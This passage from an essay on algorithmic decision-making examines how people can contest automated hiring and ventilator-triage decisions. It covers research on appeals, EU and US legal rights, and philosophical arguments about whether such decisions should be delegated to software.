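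This answers the objection to triage as such, but it doesn't settle which triage rule people should endorse. A 70-year-old could have decent reasons to endorse prioritizing patients by their chance of survival and to reject prioritizing them by life-years saved, and a 30-year-old could have decent reasons for the opposite view. Rubel and his co-authors admit that they have no general account of which demands a system can reasonably place on people, because this varies so much between fields. An employer may think it reasonable to require recent, unbroken experience from a developer, while Ines thinks it unreasonable to expect her to have left her father without care. The test is much more useful against a screener whose results depend on the order of the résumés, since neither Ines nor the employer has a reason to endorse that.

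### What does it take to contest a decision?

A right to object is little use to someone who doesn't know that a decision has been made. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions from companies, academics, public bodies and others on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles, and pieced together the steps of a challenge. A person has to learn of the decision and how to contest it, get some explanation, reach a reviewer, and receive a new decision. None of the submissions described in any detail how a person should reach a reviewer.

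Most submitters wanted people to challenge AI decisions through the processes they already use against human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, for instance, thought medical complaint bodies should keep handling complaints about care. These bodies are suited to a complaint that a doctor used the wrong blood test, but Deakin University pointed out that people might need new institutions to challenge the design of an algorithm.

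The submissions also disagreed about how broad a challenge should be. Australia's draft principle covered the "use or output" of an algorithm, and many respondents wanted to add its training data, its decision rules and its effects on groups. Some wanted group actions, because one person can rarely detect discrimination from her own result. Lyons and colleagues warn that most of their sample came from universities and business, so people likely to be harmed by such systems were underrepresented.

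Researchers who study explanations often use a narrower idea of contestability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, as distinct from recourse, which helps someone get a better result next time. Ines has recourse if she learns that 18 more months in her job would get her through, but she can contest the rejection if she learns that the software counted 18 months instead of 38. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes a stronger kind of explanation, from which a candidate would learn how many points she lost to stand-ins for a protected trait and whether she would otherwise have advanced.

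Even a perfect explanation may not address the values behind a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates an organisation's ethical norms from the factual beliefs it combines with them, and deals only with challenges to the beliefs. That is sensible for a technical paper, but a tool built on this work could help Ines show only that the software misjudged her skills, not that the employer puts too much weight on continuity.

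Long chains of suppliers also make decisions harder to contest. An employer may buy a screener from one company, which uses another company's language model and a third company's résumé parser. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) found, in formal results and experiments, that explanations become less faithful as such a chain grows longer and wider, so Ines may get a clear explanation that is wrong. *From Stem to Stern*, a workshop proposal by Balayn, Alfrink and colleagues (2024), adds that when many companies contribute to an output, it is unclear which one has to answer a complaint. For example, the parser's maker could fix an error that dropped a job title from Ines's résumé, but only the employer could offer her an interview.

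Legal help doesn't remove these obstacles. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in American public defence about software that the government uses in criminal cases, such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. Defenders struggled to learn how companies had developed the software, to find experts they could afford, and to persuade judges and jurors to doubt its results. Several described prosecutors and companies withdrawing the software evidence once a judge had allowed a close examination. This may help the defendant, but it leaves the software unexamined for the next case. A company could avoid scrutiny in a similar way by settling with any applicant who gets close to seeing its model.

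### Do appeals change outcomes?

The nearest tests come from outside hiring and triage. *AppealMod* (2023) reports a field experiment on content moderation in which moderators granted 90 of 880 users' appeals, about 10 per cent. The researchers required some users to complete an extra process before moderators dealt with their appeals. This did not noticeably change the success rate, and the users who dropped out tended to be those whose first messages suggested a weak case. A short form might therefore save reviewers some work without shutting out good appeals, although a grieving relative may find a form harder than a banned user does.

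How much an appeal can achieve also depends on the allocation rule. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), participants competed for school places under two procedures. Under immediate acceptance, a school fills its places for good with applicants who ranked it first, so a pupil can lose a place to someone with lower priority. Under deferred acceptance, places stay provisional until the end, which prevents this. Participants filed about 4 appeals over ten rounds under immediate acceptance and between 6 and 7 under deferred acceptance. The appeals under immediate acceptance did much more good because some validly claimed that a pupil with lower priority had taken a place. Deferred acceptance left no such claims to make, so an appeal could succeed only by chance.

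A hospital or employer can't judge its rule by counting appeals. Many appeals may fail because staff correctly applied a rule that is itself disputed. There may also be few appeals because nobody knew how to make one.

Appeals can create new unfairness when some people use them more than others. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines this risk in property tax assessments, where owners of expensive homes might win enough reductions to undo the gains from a fairer algorithm. In hiring, an applicant with a lawyer in the family is more likely to ask for a review. When an appeal succeeds because of a fault in the rejection, the employer could reduce this advantage by checking every other rejection with the same fault.

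People may also want appeals for reasons other than correcting mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, American job seekers valued a right of appeal as much when the hiring system rarely erred as when it often did. They cared more about who decides, and about rights they could use themselves, than about an audit of the whole system. Applicants may want someone to hear them even if the answer stays the same. But they may instead have assumed that an appeal against an error-prone system would fail, which would hide any extra value they put on correcting errors.

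Collective protest has sometimes succeeded where individual appeals could not. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had proposed, and the model lowered almost 40 per cent of them at A-level. Students protested with signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me", as Balayn and colleagues recall. The government abandoned the model's grades within days and lifted its cap on university places so that universities could take more of the students whose grades had gone up. A hospital that admits it ranked patients badly can't add ventilators as easily as the government added university places.

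### Which targets do legal rights reach?

In the EU, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It applies to solely automated decisions that an organisation makes because a contract requires them or the person has consented. If legislation authorises the automated decision, it must include its own safeguards. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance suggests that the right to contest requires an internal review but does not specify how to carry it out. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the value of these rules, partly because they cover only "solely" automated decisions, and that an earlier European version had no practical effect.

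Scholars also disputed whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of a decision made about them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) treats an explanation as a precondition for contesting such a decision. The EU's highest court took a similar view on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, listed as case C-203/22 in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

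The court said that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. From a good answer, Ines would learn that a longer unbroken period of work would have changed her result. She could use this to prove a mistake of fact or application. She would also learn part of the rule, but the employer would not have to change it.

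Article 86 of the AI Act will cover some decisions in which a person took part. It entitles people seriously affected by a decision to a clear explanation of its main elements and of the role that a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment or emergency triage, played in it. It does not entitle them to a new decision. Since the right to an explanation depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

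US law gives people no general right to an explanation. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but employers have no equivalent federal duty when they reject applicants. Some states are adding rights of their own.

Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new act covers software that materially influences decisions in employment, healthcare and other fields. People will receive notice that an organisation uses such software and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, a plain description of its role. They will be able to correct false data and ask for human review. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defined a meaningful reviewer as a trained person who looks at the underlying evidence, can override the decision and does not simply defer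 to the software.

These duties start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay them. The state's attorney general will enforce the act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. A description that arrives after 30 days could still help Ines, but it would come too late for a patient who needed a ventilator that night.

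California's privacy rules, which businesses must follow by the same date, protect applicants less. The law firm Littler explains that they cover employers that use automated tools without meaningful human involvement, and that they give applicants notice, access to information and a right to opt out. But the National Law Review reports that a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Under a separate exception for hiring, an employer doesn't have to offer Ines either an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination.

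California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026). From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and a person must corroborate any such decision that relies primarily on software. The law does not cover job applicants. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring too, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

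| Right | Starts | Targets within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | In force | The facts, the application of the rule and, in a single case, the delegation |
| GDPR right to an explanation | In force | Evidence about the facts, the application and part of the rule |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably December 2027 | Evidence about the same three, and about how much the organisation delegated |
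| Colorado's act | January 2027 | The facts, the application and, in a single case, the delegation |
| California's privacy rules | January 2027 | The delegation, unless an exception applies |

None of these rights lets a person demand a different rule or question who set it. Patients can sometimes do so by commenting on a draft protocol or asking a court to review a public body's powers. Applicants to a private company can challenge a discriminatory rule but otherwise have very little say. German law comes closest to giving applicants a say through someone else, because an employer with a works council needs its consent to guidelines for selecting new employees, including those drawn up with AI. But the council represents existing staff, who may prefer a rule that excludes Ines.

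## Should such decisions be delegated at all?

Applicants to private employers have little say over a rule once it is in use, so it matters a great deal whether the employer should have handed the decision to software. Supporters of delegation can point to real weaknesses in human judgement, such as how often experts disagree about the same case.

### The case for delegation

Ramos, Perondi and colleagues (2016), in *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions for intensive care unit admission*, measured this disagreement at a large hospital in São Paulo. Nine senior physicians read descriptions of 40 real patients whose doctors had asked for an intensive care bed, and sorted the patients into four priority levels. The typical pair of physicians agreed on only 49 per cent of the patients. The physicians also answered four questions about each patient's required treatment, existing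 illnesses, independence in daily life and likely outcome. When a program turned these answers into a priority, agreement rose to 64 per cent.

The program made a patient's priority depend less on which physician was on duty, but it didn't clearly improve the priorities. Two investigators with full access to the records set a reference priority for each patient, and the program's priorities were not significantly closer to these than the physicians' own. Inconsistency also remained because physicians still answered the program's questions, and they agreed least about the likely outcome.

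Software is also fast. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, and found an average of 2,404 applications per position. They consider it infeasible for people to review them all. But at the median of 31 seconds per résumé mentioned earlier, one recruiter could read 2,404 in about 21 hours. Software therefore mainly saves the employer the cost of two or three working days per vacancy, since people could do the review without it. In triage, speed matters most when patients first arrive. New York's later reassessments are at least 48 hours apart, which usually gives a committee time to choose once it has the scores.

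A third advantage is that people can test a program before it affects anyone. Ramos and colleagues ran theirs on 603 real requests for intensive care without showing the results to the staff who made the decisions. About 66 per cent of the patients it ranked lowest died in hospital, compared with 36 per cent of those it ranked highest. The test also showed that the hospital had followed the official priorities only loosely, admitting 65 per cent of the highest-priority patients and 53 per cent of the lowest.

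Tests for bias have to examine each position separately, though, because pooled results can hide disparities. Across all the positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. This meets the four-fifths benchmark, and the company's researchers had earlier reported similar results. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap for Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data. Nobody could have found this without the vendor's records, which most applicants and regulators never see.

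Delegation might also relieve clinicians of choosing who dies. *Experiences of Moral Distress in Canadian Intensive Care Unit Professionals* defines moral distress as what people suffer when institutional or other constraints stop them from acting on their deepest moral commitments. In the survey behind *Addressing clinician moral distress*, 261 of 323 clinicians reported some moral distress at the peak of the pandemic, although the survey dealt with conversations about life support, not rationing. A physician quoted in *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak* felt like a judge deciding who would live, and said, "I became like a robot to survive."

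Some of this distress came from unstable rules. Physicians in the same study felt a deep sense of injustice when selection criteria kept changing or colleagues interpreted them differently. A fixed program could reduce both problems. But several doctors in *Experience of moral distress among doctors at emergency departments in Stockholm* were troubled by having to follow stricter triage criteria, while others found that clear guidelines protected them.

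Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, observed 41 clinicians and ethicists in Washington state as they practised sorting patients by chance of survival. One critical care physician found the task easier because the team only estimated prognoses and someone else would allocate the beds. Another said that people can't separate such an estimate from its consequences. So dividing the work among people already brings some relief, and the simulations didn't test whether software would bring more. The relief Danaher hopes for is also limited, because a doctor who thinks a program has chosen the wrong patient but has to carry out its choice is in the position that causes moral distress.

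### What if nobody knows which decision is better?

People who favour machines often argue that nobody has a right to a human decision, only to a better one. The legal scholar Courtney Cox questions this argument in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), an article about replacing judges, because it assumes that we know what "better" means. We are often uncertain about what we ought to do even when we know all the facts, which she calls normative uncertainty. This differs from disagreement, because a hospital director may be unsure whether life-years should count even if nobody disagrees with her.

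The usual solution is to pick the most plausible moral theory and program the machine to follow it. Cox gives two reasons why this is irrational, and both apply to triage. Suppose hospital staff must choose between a child and an adult with the same prospects. They are 51 per cent confident that either choice is acceptable and 49 per cent confident that the child must come first. Choosing the child is acceptable on both views, but a program that follows only the more likely view might choose the adult.

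Picking one theory also ignores how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the hospital is 90 per cent confident that it should move a ventilator to a patient with slightly better prospects, and 10 per cent confident that doing so is a grave wrong. Let wrongly leaving the ventilator where it is count as 1 and wrongly moving it as 20:

expected seriousness of leaving it = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

expected seriousness of moving it = 0.1 × 20 = 2.0

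The hospital should leave the ventilator where it is, although it thinks moving it is probably right.

Software could do this arithmetic too, but someone has to supply the 20, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare how serious a mistake is according to rival theories. Cox admits that nobody has solved this problem, which human decision-makers also face. She also rejects the popular argument that human judges are preferable because they can explain their decisions and machines can't. A judge who hedges sensibly between theories will seldom write an opinion that fully describes how she reached her ruling.

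Cox would instead ask how many cases we should settle at once. A conventional program settles thousands in advance, whereas a person can decide one and reconsider before the next. Settling many at once suits self-driving cars, since there is no time for debate on the road, while deciding case by case may suit courts, whose job includes confronting hard cases. By the same reasoning, a triage rule should probably cover many cases, and a choice between two job finalists should probably settle only that case. Cox leaves room for machines that recognise their own uncertainty and ask people questions, or that help people find flaws in their reasoning. Her objection is therefore strongest against software that fixes one answer to an open moral question.

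### A duty to one another

The philosopher Christine Susienka objects to delegation even when the machine is right. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), she argues that every person is owed recognition respect, which means being taken seriously as a moral equal. When a decision will change someone's life, a human who understands what is at stake for that person must endorse it and carry its weight. An AI system can't do this, in her view, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A doctor who merely reports its output fails the patient, even if every expert would have reached the same conclusion.

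Susienka thinks delegation also harms the people who delegate. Judges who have to apply a harsh law to the person in front of them keep asking whether the law is right. If software applies it for them, they may stop asking and lose some of their capacity for judgement. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) also worries that people and companies who delegate hard choices give up authorship of their own commitments. Chang's proposal to hand such choices back to people would address this worry.

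Susienka thinks it isn't enough for a person to sign off on the machine's recommendation. She doubts that reviewers would often overrule the system, and cites Karen Yeung's warning that they could become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for something they only partly control. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation should settle which ones.

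Her argument fits ventilator triage less well than it seems to. Her main examples are doctors and judges with an existing duty to a particular person, and she says her cases are less urgent than those involving weapons or self-driving cars. If recognition requires someone to look closely at the individual, New York's triage committee also fails to provide it, because it never meets the patient. A hospital could still meet part of the demand if named people took responsibility for the rule and a doctor who understood it explained the decision to the family.

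Recruiters usually have no earlier relationship with applicants, and a recruiter who spends 31 seconds on a résumé gives the applicant little recognition. The argument is stronger for finalists, who have met the employer and talked about their lives.

Susienka's further claim that we can infer nothing about an individual case from statistics goes too far, since doctors base their own prognoses on what happened to similar patients. But a patient can fairly ask someone to check whether she differs from those patients in a way that matters, and a program can use only the differences recorded in its data.

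### One screener, many employers

A third objection is that when many institutions rely on the same system, more people are rejected by all of them. Suppose a group of people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects 80 per cent of them. If the employers judge independently, the probability that all ten reject an applicant is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If all ten use the same screener with the same criteria, the probability is 80 per cent. If five share a screener and the other five judge independently, it is 0.8 × 0.8⁵, or about 26 per cent.

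| | All independent | Five share a screener | All share a screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by every employer | 107 | 262 | 800 |
| Shortlisted at least once | 893 | 738 | 200 |
| Total places on shortlists | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the last column as the extreme case, in which lucky candidates get an interview everywhere and unlucky ones get none. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale is unfair even if the screener is accurate overall, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports. They think so even if the excluded people don't belong to any recognisable group. In later work, Creel adds that those people could reasonably reject the arrangement if an alternative that burdened employers little, such as some randomisation by each employer, would exclude fewer people.

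Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that who gets a job matters most. If each of the ten employers hires one person, 990 of the 1,000 applicants get none of these jobs, whether or not the employers share a screener. Rejection by one firm needn't mean rejection by all, because the runner-up moves to the top of a shared ranking once the first firm has hired its favourite. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect in a single ranking than in ten that interact.

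This reply is strong against the claim that shared screeners create unemployment, but weaker against the complaint of an applicant whose résumé was misread. If a shared résumé parser omits Ines's first job, she loses her chance at all ten employers because of one mistake, and it doesn't help her that the number of jobs is unchanged. Hedden and Raghavan also study a simplified market in which algorithms rank everyone and make the final choice. In a real market, an interview can reveal strengths that the screener missed, so who reaches the interview affects who gets the job.

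They take more seriously a different objection, that ten different algorithms pool more information than one and are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. They say a vendor could recover these benefits by combining many algorithms into one, but they are unsure whether that is practical.

The pymetrics data cover one part of the real market. Applicants play online games, and the company trains a model for each client on how at least 50 of the client's current employees played. It reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so different models often judge the same performance. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections. The table compares the observed rates at which applicants were rejected everywhere they applied with rough calculations for the two extremes, based on that average.

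| Number of applications | If judged independently | Observed | If judged by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 10% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% | 42% |

Real applicants' results were thus much closer to what independent decisions would produce than to what a single shared judgement would, but far more applicants failed everywhere than chance would predict. Only 42 models served more than one company, and most people applied for just one pymetrics position. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant who applied fairly widely would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

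The excess doesn't show how many good candidates lost out, because the study has no data on job performance and some people may have suited none of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compare the excess with results from Kline and colleagues' fictitious applications, where the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues designed those applicants to be about equally appealing, which would make the rejections look independent even if employers agreed about real people. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the shared vendor caused the whole difference.

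The rest of the hiring market could be more varied, since employers use many vendors. But it could also be less varied than it looks, because *Algorithmic Pluralism* points out that different vendors' products can share the same underlying model, and so the same errors.

Variety in decision rules is much less useful in triage than in hiring. A patient in respiratory failure can't try several hospitals, and if each uses a different rule, her survival may depend on where the ambulance takes her. A single rule for the region treats patients alike, but a fault in it would affect all of them.

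### Four ways to divide the work

Hospitals and employers can delegate part of a decision and keep the rest.

| Division of labour | Time needed | Chance to undo mistakes | Clarity of the rule | What a person can appeal against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software predicts and people weigh | Most, since people consider every case | Good before the decision takes effect | Low unless people write down their priorities | The prediction, and the weighing if someone recorded it |
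| People fix the weights and software applies them | Little once people agree on the weights | Poor in triage without a pause; good in hiring until someone fills the job | High if the institution publishes the weights | The facts and the calculation |
| Software decides clear cases and passes on the rest | Moderate | Good for the cases people see | Depends on how precisely people define "clear" | Whether the case was clear, and the person's reasons if not |
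| Software decides everything | Least | Poor in triage; possible in hiring if the applicant finds out | Low if the software also sets the weights | Little beyond errors in the data |

Letting people weigh the software's predictions suits the last stage of hiring, because an employer has days to compare a few finalists, can interview them again and can record what it values. In a ventilator shortage, it would bring back the disagreement that Ramos and colleagues found in São Paulo, with greater time pressure and more room for favouritism.

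For triage, the strongest candidate for delegation is a rule whose weights people set in public before the emergency. Software can then apply it to every patient the same way, and families can check the inputs. Because death is irreversible, a clinician should confirm the data before the hospital withdraws a ventilator. Someone also has to handle cases the rule's authors overlooked. In hiring, a published points table works for the first screening, because a rejected applicant can recalculate her score while the job is still open. The table will treat some applicants with unusual careers badly, so the employer also needs a way to correct it.

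Having software pass unclear cases to people is a compromise that helps least where values conflict sharply. A triage case is clear if every rule the hospital takes seriously favours the same patient. In the earlier example of three patients, each rule favoured a different person, so the software would pass the case back to the committee. The arrangement could save a lot of work in hiring. If software settled nine-tenths of 2,404 applications, a recruiter could read the remaining 240 in about two hours.

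But software can be wrong about which cases are clear, as Llama 3.1 8B was when it picked weaker candidates in Castleman and colleagues' tests. A person would review the cases the software referred to them, but no one would notice a confident mistake unless the employer also checked a sample of the rejections.

Full delegation is hardest to defend in triage. It saves a committee some time, but it leaves the family of a patient who loses a ventilator with no human judgement to dispute, and perhaps no rule either. In hiring, the harm is easier to repair, and a small error at one employer may do an applicant little harm. The case for delegation weakens as more employers adopt the same system, because applicants then have fewer other places to try.

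### What do people accept?

The clinicians in the Washington simulations were willing to work under a common rule. At first several wanted more information than the standard form gave them, but one physician said the teams soon "fell into line". Another trusted the form more because 70 to 100 physicians had contributed to it, and a third thought the process would have more authority if it came from the state. An emergency physician described the later decisions as "clearer, but also colder". Some clinicians missed seeing the patient, because they often learn something that way that they can't put into numbers.

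The participants were less comfortable with chance. One emergency physician objected to drawing lots between patients in the same category: "We need humans to make this decision". The remark was about lotteries, not software, but it suggests that a program following New York's protocol could meet resistance even if it made no mistakes. Butler and colleagues interviewed 21 of the participants, mostly senior staff who had volunteered for triage work, so other clinicians may be less accepting.

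Job seekers in the American experiment described earlier preferred a person to decide after the AI. This favours letting people weigh the software's predictions, although a recruiter who sees only the software's shortlist would also technically be deciding after the AI. The British surveys on ventilators covered which features of a patient should count, but not who should apply the rule. A hospital that consults the public would have to ask about both, since someone may want to prioritise the patient most likely to survive and still want a doctor to judge who that is.
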